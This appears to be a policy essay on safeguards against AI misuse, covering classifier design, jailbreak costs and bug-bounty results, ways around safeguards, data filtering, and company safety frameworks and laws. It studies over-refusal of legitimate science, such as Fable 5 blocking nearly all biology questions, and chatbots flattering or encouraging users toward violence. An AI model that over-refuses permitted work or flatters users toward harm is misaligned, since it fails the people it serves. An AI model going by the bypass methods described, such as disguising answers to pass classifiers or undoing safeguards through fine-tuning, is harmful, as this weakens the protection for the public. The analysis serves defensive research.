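These prices are rough estimates that assume a low-effort attacker who has the toolkit. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A price of $14,000 would probably stop an angry teenager but not a government. The expense also matters because the company has more chances to notice an attacker who needs thousands of attempts.

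A willing actor can also choose which model to ask. FAR.AI concludes that safety across the industry depends heavily on the least guarded models available, since someone refused by one model will probably try another. In the N × w × p model, p depends on the best help a person can get anywhere. Safeguards on a model still reduce the danger if it is much more capable than the poorly guarded ones, because the attacker then has to settle for worse answers.

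### Classifiers on prompts and answers

Classifiers work separately from the model's own training to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The company wrote rules for what was harmful or acceptable, used them to generate artificial examples, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

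Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Their new system therefore reads the two together. It works in stages to save money:

1. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every conversation as the model writes. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already done the computing.
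2. If the score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model examines the exchange.
3. The system takes a weighted average of the two scores and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe, since each one only leads to a closer look. The table compares the final system with its predecessors, including Anthropic's re-creation of the earlier design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

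| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well established. The gain in security is less certain because it is estimated from very few vulnerabilities. Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. If the system were no better than the earlier design, they would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such attacks on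 the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

A jailbreak that works may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets an answer this way gains less than an honest user would, although the gap between the two scores suggests that better jailbreaks could preserve more of the model's ability.

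#### What broad classifiers cost honest users

A refusal rate of 0.05% is about one request in 2,000, which few people would notice. But those classifiers covered a fairly narrow range of weapons-related content. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it decided that a narrow range was no longer enough, and its new classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry as well as offensive hacking. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model then answered, so the user got weaker help instead of a refusal.

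An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing them all is probably impossible. It aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

Much of the burden of this protection fell on scientists. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. On a test of graduate-level science, it scored 93% when the older model could answer in its place, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. A system can therefore be almost useless to one profession even if its safeguards affect an average of 5% of sessions.

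Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company accepted this. Useful and dangerous biology often involve the same work. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology at first so that it could release the model for other uses weeks or months sooner. In August it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. After that, questions about symptoms and lab results mostly got through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design did not.

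*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests that Fable 5.2 stopped blocking were harmless, and the earlier classifiers had been blocking honest people for little benefit.

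### Whether a request reveals an intention

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model can ever sort good requests from bad ones. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping a bioterrorist, and Fable 5 nearly did so at its launch.

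They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use what it produces. Email scanners, for instance, can check links in emails. A person can also split a harmful aim into questions that each look harmless, so judging each request separately would miss some misuse even if every judgment were correct.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The newer evidence favours this modest position. A classifier that blocks a whole subject applies regardless of why anyone is asking, so it is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm of turning away people who ask for legitimate reasons.

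Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning in one case. A model can't tell whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, but they think refusing all such requests is a worthwhile tradeoff, while refusing all requests for emails would not be. They also make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the purpose. The remaining disagreement is about which other subjects justify refusing every request.

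Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this balance the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They would restrict what an AI can do, or who can use it, when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be well targeted. Restricting detailed help with a pandemic virus meets these conditions much more easily than restricting facts about fire alarms. Many installers and landlords need those facts, and an arsonist could use them to burn one building.

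#### A base-rate example

Suppose a million people ask about a sensitive subject and one in 10,000 is malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious askers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 people flagged (0.94%) are malicious. The detector is good by most standards, but it wrongly flags one in 100 honest people, and there are so many honest people that these false alarms far outnumber the malicious people. For half of those flagged to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

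Whether such a detector is useful depends on what happens to the people it flags. It wrongly flags about 105 honest people for each malicious one it catches. If the company only gives flagged people a weaker answer, doing so is worthwhile when a full answer to one malicious person does more than about 105 times as much harm as a weaker answer to one honest person. That is easily true for questions about mass-casualty weapons but may not be for questions about locks. If the company instead reports everyone flagged to the police, officers will visit 9,999 innocent people.

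The result also depends on who asks. In the earlier fire-alarm example, about one in 200 of those who asked was an arsonist. At that rate, about a third of the same detector's flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate can also vary between groups. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.05% across all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, and noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. A biologist may therefore face a much higher rate than the average user.

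### Checking who is asking

Developers can learn more about a user than one request reveals. Anderljung and Hazell suggest "Know Your Customer" checks, like those banks use, in which a developer compares users with lists of known scammers or suspected terrorists. In 2026, however, developers mostly used identity checks to decide which users to trust with more access.

Anthropic offers *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, to vetted security teams and life scientists. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service after reviewing, among other things, their biological safety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

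Vetting reduces w among the people who get the fullest answers, and it spares honest scientists many false alarms. But it favours people with the right employer. OpenAI's programme is open only to institutions that have service agreements with the company, which excludes honest independent researchers. Approval for one service also may not give a scientist the fullest answers. In August 2026, Anthropic offered a plan to verified heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, but those in biology and chemistry were still limited to its less capable Opus models.

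The people who pass vetting are also those best able to use the answers. Suppose willing people are a tenth as common among vetted users as among the public, but a willing scientist is 20 times as likely to succeed as a willing member of the public. The expected harm per user, w × p, would then be twice as high among vetted users. The total danger would still fall because there are far fewer of them, but a company has good reason to keep monitoring accounts it has approved.

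### Watching accounts and telling the police

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives. An investigator can look at hundreds of messages from one account, and may have a real attack to compare them with. They add that the risk of suspension or prosecution could deter people, in which case monitoring lowers w as well as p.

In the base-rate example, extra evidence can make flags much more reliable. If the company gave everyone three checks with independent results, each as accurate as the original detector, 0.94% of the people flagged once would be malicious, compared with about 47% of those flagged twice and nearly 99% of those flagged three times. Requiring three flags would still catch about 86 of the 100 malicious askers.

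Real results would be worse, because false alarms are seldom independent. A virologist who sets off the detector once will probably set it off again for the same innocent reason. A different kind of evidence, such as a named target or a grievance, is more useful for identifying harmful intent than repeated questions about the same subject.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to find attacks spread over many requests. It says it logs every time an employee looks at the data. Some customers lose privacy they used to have, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

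Monitoring also takes labour. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 10,094 people flagged in the example, the work would take about 2,500 hours and find 95 malicious people. The reviewer then has to decide whether to call the police, as OpenAI's staff had to in the Tumbler Ridge case, without knowing whether the person intends harm. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, note that the intentions of people who might misuse AI are hard to establish.

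Anderljung and Hazell propose a narrower form of reporting, in which the provider can trace a text back to the user if the police present a warrant. The provider could store everything its model writes, or watermark it with a statistical pattern of word choice that software can detect. Storing the text threatens privacy, and users may remove the watermark by paraphrasing the text with another AI. Tracing helps most with texts that attackers send out, such as fraudulent emails, because instructions that someone reads at home and follows may never reach an investigator.

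### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't give out information it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models from scratch without texts related to biological threats. Their simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two words from a list of suspicious ones, which removed about 8% of the documents. In another version, a small classifier rechecked some of the discarded documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

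The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models. Within a few hundred steps, fine-tuning can undo most safeguards added after training. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the other safeguards.

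Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models used it well. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could read it without the AI, so the uplift may be small. Zhang and colleagues' long virology task weakly supports this point, since novices who had the relevant paper did no better with AI than without it. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked answers based on a supplied passage. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

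These models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the tests measured knowledge with quiz questions rather than laboratory work. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that remains.

Later results are mixed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by repeatedly training a model to get worse at predicting medical text, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while it learned everything else. Restoring the model to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone, though the model had only a billion parameters. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering can be undone fairly easily in models trained on protein sequences. All the data in that study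 came from public sources, so an attacker could collect the data that the filter had removed.

Filters also remove good material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents wastes the rest. It also cites evidence that a model that has seen less of a dangerous subject can be harder to train to refuse questions about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering is therefore poorly suited to preventing persuasion, because no separate body of texts teaches a model to flatter someone or convince them that their brother is a thief.

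Filtering could still reduce the burden on honest scientists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model and supply it from a separate database when a trusted user asks. The filtered model's ability to use dangerous information from supplied passages, otherwise a weakness, would then be useful as long as the provider controls the database.

### Models that anyone can download

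Most of these safeguards work only while the provider runs the model. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers, where the provider can't check identities, watch accounts or require a classifier. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The developer can't withdraw copies that people already have.

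Filtering knowledge out of the training data is an exception, because a downloaded model lacks that knowledge until someone supplies it. This is the main reason to develop filtering further despite its faults. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has other ways to block an answer.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on other models can achieve. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. F5 (2026), a security company that sells protection for AI systems, reported in August that the gap was narrowing in ability but not in security. All 13 downloadable models in Reflection AI's comparison scored above the experts on a test about dangerous pathogens. Once a free model can answer a question well, blocking the same answer on other models does little to keep p down. A safeguard on the strongest closed model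 may therefore delay access to dangerous answers by only months, though governments and companies could use those months to strengthen other defences.

An open release may still add little danger. Narayanan and Kapoor report that they and others found a low marginal risk from open models in finding software flaws, but a substantial one in making sexual images of people without their consent. Their judgement about software dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to today's models, which are far better at hacking, but their method of assessing marginal risk separately for each harm still applies. Open models also have benefits that closed ones can't easily match. Researchers can inspect and modify them, and scientists whose requests are repeatedly blocked by a company's classifier can use them without asking permission.

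### Controls outside the AI

Someone who has good instructions for making a virus still needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works the same whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook. The company also sees a specific order instead of a vague question.

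In the earlier example, an attacker had to know how to carry out the attack and get the materials unnoticed. Good advice on how to carry it out raised p from 1% to 5%. If better screening lowers the chance of getting the materials unnoticed from 10% to 2%, p returns to 1%, even though the AI still answers every question.

Anderljung and Hazell point to the controls on chemical weapons, which restrict the ingredients much more than the information. This approach requires an ingredient that is rare, dangerous and easy to recognize. It does little against arson or a stabbing, because nobody can vet every buyer of matches or kitchen knives. For the warehouse, the better outside control is an alarm that still works when an arsonist knows its design.

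According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026), RAND holds that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, and recommends combining limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Combining imperfect safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Someone who poses as a scientist might fool a classifier, an identity check and a DNA company with the same false story, so the three together offer less protection than their separate success rates suggest.

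### Protecting readers from persuasion and encouragement

A classifier has little to detect when a chatbot gradually talks someone into harm, because the user may never make a harmful request and each reply may look safe on its own. For example, ChatGPT called the Tumbler Ridge attacker's device "super cute", a remark that would be harmless in almost any other conversation. Safeguards against persuading therefore depend more on how the model behaves with all users.

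Developers can train a model to avoid manipulation, for example by rewarding answers that don't use false urgency or appeal to guilt. This respects users, but it may not make the model much less persuasive, since Akbulut and colleagues found that more manipulative techniques did not reliably change more minds. Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories provides better evidence for requiring accuracy. That requirement sacrifices almost nothing, but it guards only against false beliefs.

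Disclosure is also easy to add, but a general notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't show readers which claims to doubt. In the contest with the debaters, participants were very bad at noticing false claims. A warning beside a particular claim, with a source, would let a willing reader check it. Slower and shorter replies might also help, since the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. But they would make a chatbot worse at nearly everything else.

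#### Flattery

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to flatter users without anyone intending it. Developers can counter this by rewarding the model for disagreeing when the user is wrong. They can also test whether it changes a correct answer when the user objects.

Training chatbots not to flatter users most directly addresses the risk of reinforcing a user's existing plan. If a chatbot had told Jaswant Singh Chail that his plan was terrible, he might still have gone ahead, but without the chatbot's approval. However, some people who want approval will move to a more agreeable chatbot, and a company that loses customers because its chatbot is less pleasant has a commercial reason to limit this training.

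#### Crisis responses

When a message suggests suicide or violence, a chatbot can give a helpline number, encourage the person to contact someone they trust, and decline to discuss methods. False alarms matter much less here than in reports to the police, because a person who is shown a helpline number unnecessarily loses only a few seconds, even if there are 105 such people for each one who needs it.

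The response has to last for the whole conversation, and ChatGPT's reportedly did not in Adam Raine's case. A test with only one alarming message would miss that failure. Even a response that works as designed may not be enough, since ChatGPT reportedly twice gave Phoenix Ikner details of a suicide hotline.

Safeguards against informing people and against reinforcing their intentions can require opposite responses from a chatbot. The safest way to avoid helping a determined attacker is to refuse and close the account. If the person is still undecided, that may end the only conversation in which anyone was arguing against the plan. A chatbot can partly resolve this by withholding the method while it keeps talking, but it often can't tell whether the person is determined or undecided.

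### The safeguards compared

The table gives a rough judgement of each measure. "Informing" covers cases where a willing actor tries to get around the measure, and "persuading" includes reinforcing.

| Safeguard | Against informing | Against persuading | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and disclosure | Almost none | Some, if specific | Readers ignore general notices |
| Training for honesty | None; makes instructions more reliable | Good against false claims | True facts can also persuade |
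| Refusals | Stops casual attempts | Stops requests for harmful arguments | Jailbreaks; other models |
| Classifiers | Strong in the best systems | Weak against slow encouragement | Blocks honest scientists |
| Removing knowledge | Promising for text models | Little | Fails if the user supplies the facts |
| Identity checks | Good for the most dangerous subjects | Little | Excludes honest outsiders; trusted insiders |
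| Account monitoring and police reports | Useful when evidence builds up | Can reveal a worsening pattern | Privacy; many false alarms |
| Screening of DNA orders and materials | Strong where an attack needs a rare ingredient | Also limits people whom AI has persuaded | No use against arson or knives |
| Training against flattery | Almost none | Aimed directly at reinforcing | Users may prefer flattery |
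| Crisis responses | Little, unless they withhold methods | Best for people still in doubt | Can fade in long conversations |

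## Which kind of harm company policies and AI laws cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they test for and the protections they will add once a model reaches a certain level of ability. They show which harms a company considers serious enough to restrict or delay a release. As of late 2026, the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all include thresholds for help with weapons capable of killing many people, but only Google DeepMind's main framework also includes one for persuasion.

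### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each from "low" to "critical". Fortune (2025) reports that the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. Under that rule, OpenAI might have had to withhold a model only because it was too persuasive.

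The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead handles persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

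In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion entirely. Mowshowitz also objected to a general policy of defending only against threats that someone can describe in detail. That objection was mainly about AI systems that copy themselves, but it applies at least as well to persuasion, because nobody can predict which conversation will lead to violence. Other experts praised the new version of the framework for its clearer risk categories.

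The five criteria suit political persuasion better than persuasion to violence. In the donation and policy experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded within months, so one can reasonably call that harm neither immediate nor irreversible. But if an AI persuades a man to burn down his brother's workshop, the damage remains even if he later changes his mind. The criteria also require a danger to be measurable. Researchers can't ethically test whether text makes people willing to kill, so this danger fails the requirement however large it is.

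OpenAI can fairly reply that rules on behaviour apply to every model, while a threshold matters only once a model reaches it. The Model Spec may well do more for ordinary users than a framework about catastrophes. But persuasion no longer has a formal test that could stop a release. OpenAI still uses its framework this way for other dangers. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

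The second version also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics that don't yet meet the criteria. In Amazon's trial, AI materially improved only the radiological plans. That trial used a different company's model, but its result suggests that OpenAI's tracked categories may also leave out some of the harm AI can do by informing people.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

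Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its own. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", again with severe results.

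Google DeepMind classes both as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. The manipulation level is therefore meant for cases where someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate other people, like the fraudster who wants a convincing email. It fits the brother's case poorly because nobody in it planned to manipulate anyone.

The company is much less sure about manipulation than about weapons. It labels the manipulation level "exploratory" and calls the research "nascent". It has a lower level for weapons attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, but no such level for manipulation. It recommends the same security against theft for both kinds of model, but for manipulation it argues against anything stricter, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. That is plausible for a propaganda campaign, which journalists and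 rival campaigns can see and answer, but less so for a private conversation that nobody else reads.

A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company was tracking manipulation and had developed new tests (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) presented the manipulation level alongside Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies. Those studies found that more manipulative techniques didn't reliably change more minds, so it isn't obvious what score should count as reaching the level.

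The framework uses two baselines. Google DeepMind measures extra harm against a world without generative AI, so the measure includes everything that successive models have added. But when it decides whether a release's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models already offer. A model only slightly better than its rivals could therefore reach the threshold on the first comparison and still look acceptable on the second. The independent review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

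### Anthropic's two documents

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **Non-novel weapons.** The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results.
- **Novel weapons.** The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now prevents most groups from developing new weapons. A well-funded team could then do without one of the few hundred or so leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

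Both thresholds are about p, since they depend on what people could do with the model's help, regardless of how many want to do it. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached only the lower threshold and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

Gupta and colleagues find that company frameworks mostly concern non-experts who receive expert-level instruction. Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns skilled teams, is a sensible exception.

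The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for persuasion. It discusses manipulation as a risk from misaligned systems, which also worried the early writers on oracles. Anthropic suggests that developers may need evidence that their models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". But its wider standard for the non-novel threshold is that users should not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the product. Read literally, this standard covers a user whom the model has talked into an attack, even though persuasion can't trigger the threshold.

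Anthropic's policy has no threshold for persuasion, but the company still tests its models for it. In a simulated covert influence campaign, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes the policy as limited to the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, so the lack of a threshold does not mean that it considers persuasion harmless. The policy has no threshold for hacking either, and the company's classifiers block a great deal of hacking.

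Anthropic's other document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation. Anthropic published it to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires leading developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says it also uses the framework to meet other legal requirements, whereas its voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be. The most likely reason for the difference is that regulators asked about manipulation, and Anthropic would not otherwise have made it one of its highest priorities.

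Ordinary usage rules cover smaller harms. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic banned the use of Claude to build networks of fake websites that sway search results and AI answers, and ended its blanket ban on personalized vote targeting. Together, the two changes put more weight on deception and less on persuasion itself. That fits the experiments, in which tailoring a conversation to the individual made little difference.

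### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet them, though following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* states that companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

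Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories therefore can't leave out persuasion even if they decide it fails their own criteria. OpenAI has signed, so it still has to assess manipulation for Europe. The Code's idea of manipulation, like Google DeepMind's, is mainly about influence over large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, rather than over a lonely user with a grievance.

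The AI Act itself comes closer to that user. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the ban, whose main elements survive in the final law. The ban applies if:

1. the system uses subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", techniques;
2. their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
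3. the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
4. this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or anyone else.

The warehouse case fails the second and third conditions because the woman had already decided and the answer left her better informed. Almost by definition, then, the ban does not cover informing people. The brother's case meets the third condition, and it also meets the fourth because harm to other people counts.

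The first condition is harder to judge. If the chatbot invented the theft, it deceived him. If the brother took the money and the chatbot merely dwelt on it, a court would have to decide whether that was manipulative, and whether a system that learned from users' ratings to agree with them does so "purposefully". Cases where a chatbot reinforces an existing intention are harder still. Jaswant Singh Chail intended to kill the Queen before he created his chatbot, so a lawyer could argue that he would have gone to Windsor Castle without its approval.

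The ban has a much lower threshold of harm than the company frameworks. One arson could count as "significant harm" under the ban, but it would fall far short of the "severe scale" in the frameworks.

### American proposals on liability

In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties pressed for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses it. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

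These proposals aren't law, and the senators' main example concerns agents, not text. But "misuse" would naturally include both a criminal who asks for instructions and a fraudster who uses a chatbot to persuade victims. The term fits the man with the brother less well, because describing a family quarrel isn't misuse. If Congress wants to cover cases like his, it will probably have to write rules about defective or negligently designed products as well as misuse.

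Liability has an advantage over a list of tracked dangers because a court can consider a death that nobody predicted. The court must then decide whether the chatbot made a difference, which the existing lawsuits show is very hard to establish. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a law that would apply before harm occurs, requiring leading developers to test for a set list of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. The list includes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control.

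### What each text covers

In every row of the table except the last, "informing" refers to severe harms such as mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. None of the company thresholds would apply to a question about a fire alarm.

| Text | Informing | Persuading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | No; the Model Spec and usage rules cover it |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Yes, at an exploratory level |
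| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, mainly on a large scale |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | No | Yes, if manipulative or deceptive |
| US Senate proposals | Yes, as misuse | Probably only when a user intends it |

### One framework or two?

A good reason to assess informing and persuading together is that their effects multiply. Suppose a company restricts a model only if it doubles w or doubles p for some harmful act. A model that raises each by 80% would not be restricted, but in the earlier example with 10 million readers, it would raise the expected number of acts from 0.1 to 0.324 a year. A model that doubled p and left w unchanged would be restricted, although it would raise the number only to 0.2.

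On the other hand, a single framework tends to apply one standard of evidence to everything, and companies have mostly designed their frameworks around weapons. Companies will tend to drop persuasion from any framework that requires measurement, as OpenAI did. A company that waits for stronger evidence than real cases and chat logs about AI persuading people to commit violence may wait indefinitely.

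The thresholds also have to count harm differently. A weapons threshold concerns a single disaster, and Gupta and colleagues included only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. If a chatbot with 800 million users led one in a million of them to kill one person, 800 people would die. That is more than most terrorist attacks kill, yet no single event would come near the threshold. It is unclear whether separate deaths like these would count together as "severe scale".

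A company has good grounds for refusing weapons requests and watching accounts because it is protecting strangers from the user. With persuasion, it often has to protect the user, who also has every right to hear an argument and change their mind. El-Sayed and colleagues note that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound health research and shame a client in the same session. A classifier that blocked persuasive text as readily as Fable 5 initially blocked biology would make a chatbot useless for politics, advertising and much ordinary advice.

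These differences are a reason to set separate thresholds, but because of the multiplication, people who have seen both sets of results should make a single decision about each release. Google DeepMind's framework already works roughly this way. Its staff would also need to ask whether a model that helps with a particular act makes people more eager to attempt it.

Even that arrangement would not cover the case of Chail, whose chatbot approved of a plan he already had. To cover cases like his, a company would need to limit how often its model encourages a troubled user over weeks of conversation, and to apply that limit even when only one death is likely.
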